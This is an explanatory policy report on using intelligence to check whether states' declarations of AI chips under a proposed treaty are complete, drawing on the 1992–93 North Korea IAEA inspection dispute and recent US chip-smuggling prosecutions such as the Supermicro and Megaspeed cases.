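# Intelligence information in judging whether AI chip declarations are complete

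## Baseline declarations and the part intelligence plays

A baseline declaration is a state's first formal statement, under an international agreement, of the AI chips it holds and where they are. No state has made one. Several groups of researchers have proposed that governments limit or monitor the computing power behind the most capable AI systems, and their plans often start with a list of existing hardware. Once a state submitted its list, the other parties would ask what it had left out. Inspectors could answer part of that question, and governments would turn to their intelligence services for much of the rest.

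An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic inside AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. It does this far faster than the general-purpose processor in a laptop. Developers train a large model by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until it performs well, using thousands of AI chips wired together to work as a single machine. A group of connected chips is called a cluster, and the buildings that house big clusters are called data centres. Because chips differ in speed, analysts add them up in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

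AI development also needs data and algorithms, but those are easy to copy and hard to count. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, singles out chips because they are physical objects, so a state can place controls on them that another state can check.

### The register in a draft treaty

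*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out in treaty language what a declaration might contain. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that regards superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task) as an extinction threat to humanity, and the draft agreement would halt its development. An agreement with much milder aims would still need similar declarations. Under the draft, states would send their declarations to the Coalition Technical Body, which would verify them and answer to an Executive Council initially made up of the United States and China.

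The duty to declare applies to any set of chips that share a site or a fast network and have a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would qualify. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would exceed the limit by accident. The limit is based on how long a secret training run would take. On fairly optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, the point at which the draft requires monitoring, and two years to reach 10^24, above which it bans training. A thousand H100s would reach 10^24 in under twelve days. Scher and colleagues call their thresholds best guesses and say the limit of 16 might have to fall to eight.

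Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each party must find all its covered clusters, move them into declared facilities where necessary, and submit a register of them. The register gives the location, type and quantity of the chips, the connections between them, and their serial numbers or other identifiers where these exist. The party must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips count as working until the verifying body has certified their destruction. Without the rules on notice and destruction, a state could explain away any missing chip as sold or scrapped.

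Some plans would track only new chips, on the grounds that production is growing so fast that today's stock will soon be a small share of the total. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share. That seems right for a treaty with a fixed ceiling on training, because a thousand unmonitored H100s would reach the ceiling in twelve days however many chips the rest of the world owned. Scher and colleagues also doubt that voluntary registration would reassure anyone, since China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips.

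The register is due on day 120, before states are expected to have found all their chips. In the timetable in the draft's appendix, states register clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more on the first day, clusters of 1,000 by day 10, clusters of 100 by day 100, and clusters of 16 only in the second year. Even an honest state would therefore probably omit some small clusters from its first declaration, and a rival that later found one could not conclude from that alone that the state had lied.

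### Where negotiations stand

As of early December 2026, no agreement in force requires states to declare their AI chips. The United States and China have announced much less. After a September summit in Washington, they said they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reported that the summit produced nothing binding on AI.

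Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, also reports that Washington had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips that same week, and that the leaders would next meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Neither side has explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

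None of this obliges anyone to count chips. Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual route to their treaty, whose second stage combines secure communication channels between officials with annual confidential disclosures, including the locations and capacities of data centres. The new incident channel somewhat resembles those communication channels, but the two governments have announced nothing like the disclosures. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the political will for their treaty did not exist, and Trump's remarks in Shenzhen give no reason to think that it has since appeared in Washington.

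### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if everything it lists is true, and complete if it lists everything the state had to declare. Inspectors can check correctness fairly mechanically by going to the address, counting the chips and comparing serial numbers. They do not have to visit every site. If 50 of a register's 1,000 entries are false, inspectors who check 60 entries at random will find at least one false entry more than 95 per cent of the time, because the chance of missing them all is roughly 0.95^60, or under 5 per cent.

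Now suppose that all 1,000 entries are true and that the state has kept another 50 clusters off the list. A sample drawn from the list cannot include any of those 50, even if the inspectors visit all 1,000 sites. Confirming entries therefore gives them no direct evidence about what is missing, but finding a single undeclared cluster would show that the declaration was incomplete.

Serial numbers offer an indirect check on whether a declaration is complete. If manufacturers' records show that 500,000 chips went to buyers in a country and its register accounts for 460,000, the other 40,000 need explaining. Scher and colleagues rely heavily on this kind of accounting. They would draw on several years of sales records, and they think that even secret government projects probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. But the method depends on accurate records, which smugglers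 do not file and a state with its own chip factories might not hand over. A shortfall also doesn't show where the missing chips are.

Both 2025 studies of AI verification allow for this problem, in different terms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper published in July 2025 by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, divides verification into two tasks. A verifier must check that the declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. The second task involves accounting for all the computing in known data centres, and making sure that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. Checking that a baseline declaration is complete mostly means looking for these hidden data centres and scattered chips. The paper's scope is narrower than the draft treaty's, though. It considers the use of thousands of chips over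 several months, so a hidden cluster of 20 chips would break the treaty but fall outside the paper's scheme.

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each a largely independent source of assurance. The first three use features inside the chips or devices attached to them. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They note that intelligence has precedents and that a state may be able to carry it out alone, but also that it is more adversarial than the other layers, its effectiveness is unclear, and third parties have trouble verifying its results. The last problem may be the most serious for a declaration, because an agency can satisfy its own government that a cluster exists and still have little it can show anyone else.

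Harack and colleagues sort verification methods by who has to take part. In cooperative verification, a "Prover" tries to demonstrate that it is keeping an agreement and a "Verifier" examines the evidence. Unilateral verification, which includes satellite imagery and intelligence operations, needs no help from the state under scrutiny. They list an "asymmetric burden of proof for verifying negative claims" among the field's difficulties. This applies to completeness, because a state can open every building its rival names and still not have proved that there are no others.

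They think unilateral methods reveal little about what computations another state is running but help show its broad activities, such as investments in computing and electricity. This broad view is very useful for checking a baseline declaration, since the first thing to establish is whether a cluster exists at all. They also make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across many separate sites with little loss of efficiency. If that is right, a declaration that omits only small data centres could still conceal a serious project.

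### What intelligence services could collect

Human intelligence is information from people, including recruited agents, defectors and informants. An electrician who wired an unlisted server hall would be a valuable source. Signals intelligence comes from intercepting communications and other electronic signals, such as messages between a chip broker and a buyer. Imagery intelligence comes from cameras and heat sensors on satellites and aircraft, which might detect a new electrical substation or an unusually warm roof. Financial intelligence tracks payments and company ownership, and could connect a large order of servers to a firm with no visible business. Open-source analysis uses only material the public can see or buy, such as company filings and commercial satellite images, so outsiders can repeat the analysis.

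Arms-control treaties call a state's remote intelligence collection on other parties "national technical means". In the draft treaty, the term covers satellite, aerial, cyber and signals collection, which the parties promise not to interfere with. The definition excludes human sources, which depend on separate whistleblower protections. Baker and colleagues, by contrast, include human, cyber and signals work in their intelligence layer and count satellite images and open-source information only as less robust supplements.

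### From a report to an inspection

Scher and colleagues want states to use their existing intelligence capabilities before the treaty takes effect to estimate the location and size of the other side's clusters. An agency that had done so could check its own list of sites against the official declaration and look for any that were missing from the declaration.

Suppose one such site is a converted warehouse, and a technician has told a foreign intelligence officer that it holds 2,000 AI chips. To weigh this report, analysts first ask how much more likely the technician would be to make it if the chips were there than if they were not (the likelihood ratio). They also look for satellite images or purchase records that support it.

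If they believe the report, their government must decide whether to share it with the verifying body, and in how much detail. The details that make a report persuasive may also let the accused state identify the person who provided the information. Agencies protect the people and techniques behind their information, known as sources and methods, and may prefer not to share the report.

If the government does go ahead, it makes an accusation, and the accused state can offer an innocent explanation or say that a rival made up the report. The last step is to inspect the warehouse. Under the draft treaty, both the United States and China must agree to the inspection, even when one of them owns the warehouse. Finding 2,000 chips would settle the matter, but an empty hall could mean either that the technician lied or that the chips were taken away by lorry the week before.

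## North Korea, 1992–93: a declaration challenged with satellite images

In 1992 and 1993, a dispute over North Korea's declaration to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks what states report about their nuclear material, followed nearly every step of the warehouse example except the inspection. The IAEA's laboratory results cast doubt on the declaration. American satellite photographs then suggested where the missing evidence might be, but North Korea refused to let inspectors look there.

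### The initial report

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985. States that join without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and have 18 months to conclude a safeguards agreement, which lets IAEA inspectors check their nuclear material. North Korea took more than six years and caused most of the delay itself, but Brookings' *A Cornered Dog Will Sometimes Bite* (2004), a history of the crisis, adds that the IAEA first sent the wrong form of agreement and corrected this only when the 18 months were up.

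The agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, and on 4 May North Korea filed its initial report, the nuclear counterpart of a baseline declaration. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997) describes some surprises in the report. Until then the Agency had officially known of little more than one small research reactor supplied by the Soviet Union. North Korea now listed a fuel factory, a working 5-megawatt reactor, two much larger reactors under construction, and a building it called the Radiochemical Laboratory. These entries were true, so the declaration was informative even though it later proved incomplete.

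The Radiochemical Laboratory was a reprocessing plant, where technicians dissolve used reactor fuel to extract plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. North Korea said it had run the plant once, in 1990, on a few damaged fuel rods from the 5-megawatt reactor, and had obtained about 90 grams of plutonium. The declared amount was roughly 1 per cent of the 8 or so kilograms that the IAEA counts as enough for one weapon.

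### What the samples showed

Inspectors took samples of the separated plutonium and the liquid waste from separating it. They also took wipe samples from inside the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which technicians handle plutonium. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) describes three ways the results contradicted the declaration.

One discrepancy concerned the dates of reprocessing. Plutonium from a reactor is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different masses. Half of one isotope, plutonium-241, decays into another element, americium-241, in about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so newly purified plutonium contains almost none, and the amount then grows at a known rate. Nearly 5 per cent of the plutonium-241 has become americium after one year, and nearly 14 per cent after three. Inspectors can therefore measure both to work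 out when the plutonium was last purified. The wipes from the glove boxes pointed to separate reprocessing campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991, but North Korea had declared only the one in 1990.

The Agency also compared the plutonium with the traces of plutonium in the waste. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of its plutonium that is plutonium-240, so the share should be the same in both if they came from the same rods. The shares differed, which implied that North Korea had processed other rods as well, and that matching waste and matching plutonium should exist somewhere. Hans Blix, the Agency's Director General, compared the plutonium and the waste to two gloves that do not match.

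Finally, the Agency calculated that the fuel had been more heavily irradiated than North Korea claimed, which again implied a larger total of plutonium.

None of these results gave the size of that total. Wipe samples can show when a reprocessing campaign took place, but not how much plutonium it produced. Inspectors considered two scenarios. If North Korea had secretly reprocessed extra fuel from the old research reactor, it had gained a few tens of grams of plutonium at most. If the extra fuel came from the 5-megawatt reactor, it might have several kilograms. Albright, using both intelligence and inspection results, put the possible amount at 6 to 13 kilograms. *North Korea, IAEA Special Inspections, and the Future of the Nonproliferation Regime* (Dembinski, 1995) reports that American officials thought North Korea might have replaced the reactor's whole core in 1989 and obtained 15 kilograms.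 Albright warned that the estimates circulating at the time might be too high because no analyst wanted to be the one who guessed too low.

North Korea said that waste from a small experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had not allowed for uneven irradiation of the fuel. Some American and IAEA officials thought these explanations might account for a few of the discrepancies, but not for the measurements from the glove boxes.

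North Korea had voluntarily let inspectors take those wipes. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of recorded conversations from an American government laboratory, a former IAEA official recalls that the North Koreans had no idea how much the Agency could learn from the wipes. The Agency had only just acquired the technique through its work in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War.

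### Two sites in the photographs

By the autumn of 1992 the Agency had good reason to think that undeclared waste existed, and waste was better to look for than plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist. But Blix told the UN Security Council, in a briefing published by the IAEA (1993), that each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. At that rate, 30 extra grams of plutonium would leave about 6 cubic metres of waste, and 6 extra kilograms would leave about 1,200. Samples from a hidden waste store could therefore help show which scenario was right.

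The United States supplied photographs of two likely stores, both inside the Yongbyon nuclear centre north of Pyongyang. One was a building 50 metres long, about 150 metres east of the Radiochemical Laboratory. Early pictures showed two storeys and a pair of trenches running to it from the laboratory, as if for pipes. Later pictures showed earth banked around the lower storey, leaving only the upper one visible.

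The other was an outdoor site with a pattern of round and square holes in concrete, typical of waste stores built for Soviet research reactors. IAEA staff knew a very similar one at Tuwaitha, outside Baghdad. Successive photographs showed workers covering the site with earth, removing the road to it and planting trees and shrubs on top. North Korea had declared a different waste store nearby, which was new and hardly used. Blix dated the covering to the autumn of 1992, when inspections were under way, but an American official told Albright it happened shortly before they began.

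Agency officials had already been inside the building on 14 September 1992. They saw a single storey with some military equipment and nothing nuclear, but they had no instruments that could have detected a basement. Three days earlier they had visited another site they suspected of holding waste and ruled it out. Albright writes that these visits came before the Agency received the intelligence. Blix's account suggests that a foreign government had already told the Agency about the sites, in which case the tip about the site it ruled out was wrong.

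Brookings reports that analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) fought the State Department to keep the photographs secret. The CIA's director, Robert Gates, eventually approved their release to strengthen the international case against North Korea, and the Clinton administration, which took office in January 1993, upheld that decision.

### Articles 73 and 77

For two months the Agency sought access to the building without formally demanding it. North Korea had earlier invited Agency officials to visit any site, declared or not, and at a meeting in Vienna that ended on 1 December, Blix asked to return to the building under that invitation and take samples. North Korea neither agreed nor refused. On 9 January 1993 Blix signalled that the Agency might have to rely on its powers of special inspection, and later that month a delegation to Pyongyang explained why the Agency needed access.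 Blix formally requested access on 9 February.

Article 73 of the safeguards agreement, reproduced in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), allows the Agency to make a special inspection if it considers that the information a state has provided, including its explanations, "is not adequate for the Agency to fulfil its responsibilities". Such an inspection goes beyond routine ones and can include places the state never declared. The Agency has to show only that it cannot do its job with the information it has, not that the state has hidden anything.

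Article 77 is more favourable to the state. The two sides must first consult, and the Agency gets access to additional places only "in agreement with" the state. A government could therefore prolong the talks indefinitely or take the matter to arbitration. Article 18 prevents such delays. If the Agency's Board of Governors, a council of 35 member states, decides that an action is "essential and urgent" for verification, it can call on the state to act without delay, even if other procedures are under way. Blix therefore needed the Board to declare access "essential and urgent".

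The Board's support was uncertain. The Agency had never used this power to enter an undeclared site, and a group of developing countries had resisted when Blix raised the subject in February 1991. The Board passed a resolution a year later, which Dembinski describes as a compromise that left the extent of the power unsettled.

### The Board meeting of February 1993

North Korea's atomic energy minister, Choi Hak Gun, came to Vienna for ten hours of talks on 20 and 21 February. Blix warned him that the Board would see satellite pictures of North Korea hiding its nuclear activities, but Choi did not give way. The Board met the next day in closed session because the material included confidential safeguards data. Agency experts explained the discrepancies in the samples and showed the black-and-white satellite photographs. The audience included governments that had shown an interest in acquiring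 nuclear weapons, such as Libya's.

Nothing quite like this had happened at the Agency before. A speaker in the PNNL conversations says that until then the Board had opposed using information that not every state could provide, which would exclude spy satellite images, though it had loosened that position after the Gulf War, when inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while they were checking its declared sites. Some governments still worried that the Agency would become dependent on the United States. After February 1993, the Agency began to use states' intelligence routinely.

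Wilson, Australia's representative on the Board, writes in *Safeguards and the IAEA Board of Governors* that the photographs "tipped the scales decisively". They were probably so persuasive because they formed a sequence in which a waste store disappears under a mound, which is hard to explain innocently. A single picture of the mound with trees on it would have meant little. Governors could follow the sequence without training in nuclear chemistry, and the Agency's staff could compare the layout with a site they knew in Iraq.

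The Board's experience with Iraq also helped, because it had been badly embarrassed and did not want to repeat that. Wilson's government was one of a small group that had lobbied other members for months, and by the time of the meeting 22 of the 35 members were sponsoring the resolution. China wanted concessions and, according to Brookings, obtained a month's grace for North Korea, long enough for an American–South Korean military exercise to finish, and wording that demanded access to two sites without ordering a "special inspection". That phrase appears only in the resolution's preamble.

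An IAEA official also told Brookings researchers that the Agency chose to "express certainty" about its analysis, since North Korea could otherwise use a small concession on one point to attack the rest. That choice is understandable, but the governors may have heard a more certain account of the samples than the evidence supported.

On 25 February the Board adopted the resolution without a vote. It declared access to the two sites essential and urgent.

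### Refusal and withdrawal

North Korea had objected in January that the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear programme, and that the Agency had relied on information from a third party. Its language hardened over the following year. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993) records that at talks in September 1993 it demanded an apology for an accusation based on "false information from the third country". By April 1994, in a memorandum circulated as the IAEA's *Communication Dated 20 April 1994 Received from the Permanent Mission* (1994), its Foreign Ministry was alleging that the United States had forged the intelligence and that the Agency had made up the discrepancies. The ministry also complained of double standards, saying that the Agency had inspected other countries more than 100 times without making the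 kind of demand it made of North Korea.

The objection about military sites was understandable, since any government would hesitate to admit foreign inspectors to a military building on the word of a state with which it was still formally at war. Blix replied that putting military equipment in a building could not exempt it from inspection when there was evidence that the building was also nuclear, and he offered to discuss ways to protect real military secrets. His officials answered the complaint about third parties by saying that the Agency's own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore information about where the missing waste might be.

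On 10 March North Korea declined to receive inspectors, citing the military exercise, and two days later it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement and reported the matter to the UN Security Council. The Board said the Agency could not verify that no nuclear material had gone into weapons, but it based its finding on the denial of access and did not find that North Korea had hidden plutonium. The photographs therefore only had to justify a request for access.

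China had let the February resolution through but opposed this one. On 11 May the Security Council adopted resolution 825 by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. The resolution called on North Korea "to comply with its safeguards agreement", as quoted in the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993), but imposed no sanctions. North Korea had long wanted direct talks with the United States. After holding them, it suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

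Inspectors never took samples at the two sites. In May 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its 5-megawatt reactor so fast, and in such disorder, that the Agency could no longer select the rods that would have shown whether the original core was still in place. An agreement with the United States that October postponed inspection of the two sites for years. American officials gained access to another suspected site, at Kumchang-ri, in 1999. But the Agency was never able to verify the initial report, according to an IAEA fact sheet covering events up to 2003. *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* (Congressional Research Service, 2009) reports that when North Korea declared its nuclear activities again in June 2008, it again rejected the first proposals for verifying the declaration.

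### Whether the samples or the photographs would have been enough

The Agency established on its own that North Korea had reprocessed fuel more than once and that the declared plutonium and waste did not match. The United States gave it satellite photographs that showed the location of the buried site and evidence of a basement that Agency officials had missed. The comparison with Iraq combined American photographs with the Agency's knowledge of Tuwaitha.

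With only the samples, Blix could still have shown that North Korea's information was inadequate, which is all that Article 73 requires. He could have asked for operating records and access to any other waste. But North Korea could have replied that there was no other waste, and the Agency would have had no site to name in its request. The argument before the Board would then have been about isotope ratios, which few diplomats could judge and for which North Korea had at least some answers.

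The photographs would have been weaker still by themselves. They showed a military building with a basement and a landscaped mound, and they came from North Korea's main enemy. Without the samples, the Agency would have had no good reply to the complaint about third-party information, and some governors already suspected that the West was using the Agency to put pressure on a small Asian state. The Agency probably needed both kinds of evidence to win the vote. Even together, they did not establish whether there were grams or kilograms of undeclared plutonium.

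### Plutonium traces and missing chips

Much of this could happen again with chips. A gap between sales records and a state's register, such as the 40,000 missing chips in the earlier example, would correspond to the mismatched samples, and photographs of an unlisted server hall would correspond to the pictures of Yongbyon. A state with chips on a military base could raise both of North Korea's objections almost unchanged.

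The comparison fails on physical evidence. Specks of plutonium remain in a glove box long after the rest has gone, and inspectors can date them because plutonium-241 decays at a rate no operator can change. Removing a chip from a server leaves no such residue. The chip's serial number may show when it was made, but not where it has been since or what it has computed. Computers keep logs, but the operator can alter or delete them. The nearest equivalent of nuclear waste is heat, which is gone soon after the machines are switched off. Electricity bills last longer, but a government hiding a cluster may be able to falsify them.

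One advantage of sales records over isotope samples is that they can show how much is missing, even if the state then blames the gap on unreported sales. The samples proved that something was missing but not how much.

Hidden chips would also be harder to spot by satellite than the two suspected waste stores. Both stores stood inside a nuclear centre that American satellites had watched for decades, and one had a distinctive Soviet layout. A few thousand chips could sit in an ordinary warehouse anywhere in the country. A state could also drive them away before inspectors arrived, which would hardly be possible with a thousand cubic metres of radioactive waste.

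## Intelligence on chip procurement and smuggling

Chips leave no residue, but the people who order, pay for and ship them keep records and talk to one another, so investigators can learn a lot about chips they have never seen. To challenge a baseline declaration, though, a government needs to know that particular chips reached the accused state, that they were still there when that state filed its register, and that the register omits them. Knowledge of a smuggling network usually doesn't establish all three.

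American export-control cases give some idea of the scale of chip smuggling. US rules bar Nvidia's most advanced chips from China. In a joint statement with the Department of Commerce, the Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, all connected with the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. Some of the details below come from guilty pleas, but most are still allegations.

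### Purchases and front companies

Chips are easiest to trace at the start of the supply chain, because Nvidia, the server makers and their distributors are mostly legitimate businesses that keep invoices, which American investigators can request. An invoice lists the model, quantity, price and date, and often leads to serial numbers. It also names the buyer, though the buyer may not intend to use the chips.

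Smugglers often buy chips through a shell company, which has little business of its own and exists mainly to be the named party in transactions, or through a "straw purchaser", who buys on someone else's behalf. Company registers may show who owns a shell company and when it was founded. A new firm with no customers and a very large order is worth checking further, although many honest AI companies would also fit that description.

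Payments can reveal the real buyer behind a front company. *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, a December 2025 release from the Department of Justice, describes an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped fund the scheme. These transfers connect the purchases to money in China, a connection the shipping papers were meant to conceal.

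Prosecutors also rely on payments in a case they announced in October 2026 against the owner of a small technology company, who is accused of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling*, 2026). Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, identifies him as Greg Lui of EarthMade Computer and adds that EarthMade received over $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months of 2024. Shipping companies normally charge for moving goods, so one that pays a Californian dealer tens of millions of dollars for servers is probably acting for somebody else.

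To learn what the people involved knew, investigators need informants, seized phones or intercepted messages, because payments don't show it. In the Gatekeeper case, prosecutors allege that Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a large Beijing technology company, agreed to tell the people inspecting the goods not to say that the goods were going to China. After officials detained a shipment, Yuan allegedly discussed what story might get it released. Such evidence also helps in judging a declaration, because it can show whether a company was deceived about the destination or chose it.

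Court documents tend to give values in dollars, which convert only roughly into the chip counts that a register uses. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, so $160 million would have bought about 5,000 of them, or fewer H200s, which cost more. In one transaction in the EarthMade indictment, Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. At that price, $300 million would buy just under 1,100 servers, which would hold about 8,500 chips if each had eight. An analyst who assumed four chips per server would get half that number.

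### Transit, delivery and installation

Chips bound for China often go through a third country first. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the bureau considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Diversion means sending goods to a user or use that the exporter's licence, or the law, does not allow. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement if they meet reporting requirements.

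Customs records show what a shipper claimed to be sending, to whom and by which route. Investigators can compare export papers from one country with import papers from the next, and look for goods that arrived and then disappeared from the records. But smugglers write the descriptions of their own goods and can falsify them. Workers in the Gatekeeper case allegedly removed Nvidia's labels in American warehouses, replaced them with labels from a fake company called "SANDKYAN", and shipped the chips as generic computer parts. Front companies, stops in Southeast Asia and relabelled goods recur across the prosecutions described in EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

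A location tracker hidden in a shipment shows where the crate is even if the shipping papers are false. But a tracker in the packaging gets left behind if somebody repacks the servers, and one inside a server shows where that server went but not where the other 200 in the consignment did. If a tracker stops transmitting, the smugglers may have found it, its battery may have run out, or the server may be in a basement that blocks the signal. Using the signal in an accusation would also show smugglers where to look for the next tracker.

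The most useful case for a future inspector to study is that of Supermicro, an American server maker. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, and two other men with conspiring to divert servers to China. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes officials who put the planned sales at billions of dollars, and CFO Dive reports that the scheme involved about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The servers went to Taiwan and then to a company in Southeast Asia, where a logistics firm allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. Fortune (2026) reports that about half a billion dollars' worth allegedly went to China in three weeks in the spring of 2025.

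The Southeast Asian company was supposed to be storing the servers in its warehouse. The defendants allegedly filled the warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas to satisfy Supermicro's compliance staff and the US Department of Commerce. Surveillance cameras filmed one defendant and another man loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them to the replicas.

Inspectors who check a register by counting machines and reading the serial numbers on them could be fooled by the same trick. They would need to switch on a random selection of machines and read the identifiers stored in the chips, or have the machines run a calculation that a replica could not. The alleged scheme would also have made two declarations wrong. The transit country's register would list servers that had left, and China's would omit servers that had arrived, unless their new owners reported them.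 A verifying body that examined each country separately might pass the first register and find no reason to question the second.

This complicates Scher and colleagues' plan to check registers against sales records. Chips that a smuggler bought through Malaysia appear in the records as sales to Malaysia, so the gap would be in Malaysia's accounts rather than China's, and would show up only if inspectors in Malaysia noticed the dummies. Intelligence about the onward route could link that gap to China.

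Installation is the most important step for a declaration and the hardest for a foreign investigator to observe. American officials can question an American supplier and work with the police in Singapore, but they can't do the same at a data centre in China. To confirm installation, they would need a technician willing to talk, an intercepted message about the delivery, or a request for spare parts or software updates that mentioned the chips' serial numbers. The evidence can therefore be strong enough to convict the exporter without showing which building the chips went to or whether anyone installed them.

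### Megaspeed

Since 2024, the US government has been investigating Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out computing on Nvidia chips. The government has had access to sales records, visited the company and reportedly put its former head under electronic surveillance. As of early December 2026, it had not publicly asserted that any of Megaspeed's chips reached China.

Scribner (2026), in *The mysterious woman at the center of Nvidia's Chinese spy scandal*, traces Megaspeed to 7Road International, the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese video-game developer. 7Road International became Megaspeed in March 2023, and a company belonging to the Chinese businesswoman Alice Huang became its sole owner. Megaspeed joined Nvidia's official list of cloud partners that year and later bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips, a figure Scribner takes from Bloomberg. At H100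 prices that would be about 150,000 chips, but the real number is probably lower because newer chips cost more.

An analyst relying on Megaspeed's formal records could have misidentified who ran it. A firm called Swiftdata bought the company in November 2023, and Huang resigned soon after. But employees told reporters that she kept running it, and when American agents visited in June 2025, they interviewed her as its chief executive.

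According to the joint statement, the Department of Commerce opened its investigation after it detected suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month, American agents and Singaporean law enforcement also carried out an end-use check, a visit to confirm that exported goods are where they should be and that the approved customer is using them. The Department of Justice then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

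The statement does not give the result of the check. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*, a Taiwanese news report (黃, 2026), notes that it also contains no charges, chip numbers or dollar values. Investigators may be holding evidence back for a trial. Still, a foreign government trying to use the case against a Chinese declaration could point to a large purchase but to no public evidence of where the chips ended up.

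The purchases can also be explained without smuggling to China. TechSpot's *US officials say a Chinese businesswoman close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026), which mostly relays reporting by the New York Times, says Megaspeed built data centres in Southeast Asia and rented their capacity to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. Chinese engineers could use the chips over the internet while the chips stayed in Southeast Asia. If all of Megaspeed's chips are in those data centres, they belong in the host countries' registers, and China would be right to omit them from its own.

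### The intelligence assessment and the president

In October 2026 the New York Times reported that American authorities had concluded that Alice Huang was working for Chinese intelligence. According to TechSpot, US agencies had kept her under electronic surveillance for at least a year. A memo that circulated among senior officials said China's Ministry of State Security had recruited her to learn about American AI chips, and possibly to influence Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation), with whom she had a close relationship.

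The Business Times' *Who is Alice Huang, the exec accused of spying on Nvidia's CEO?* (2026), a Reuters story, draws on more than 30 financial records and corporate filings that document Huang's career and her controlling stake in Megaspeed. Reuters could not verify that she was a spy, and China denies the allegation. Public filings can show ownership but are unlikely to mention work for an intelligence service.

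Even if the assessment is right, it is mainly about a person's loyalties. An intercepted conversation with a ministry officer could be excellent evidence that she was an agent but poor evidence of where a server is. The tasks in the memo were to gather information and perhaps influence a chief executive, and neither required her to move chips into China. She might have had a reason to keep Megaspeed's exports legal, since a smuggling inquiry could end her access to Nvidia. But if investigators did find diverted chips, a link to the ministry would make it harder for Beijing to deny knowing about them.

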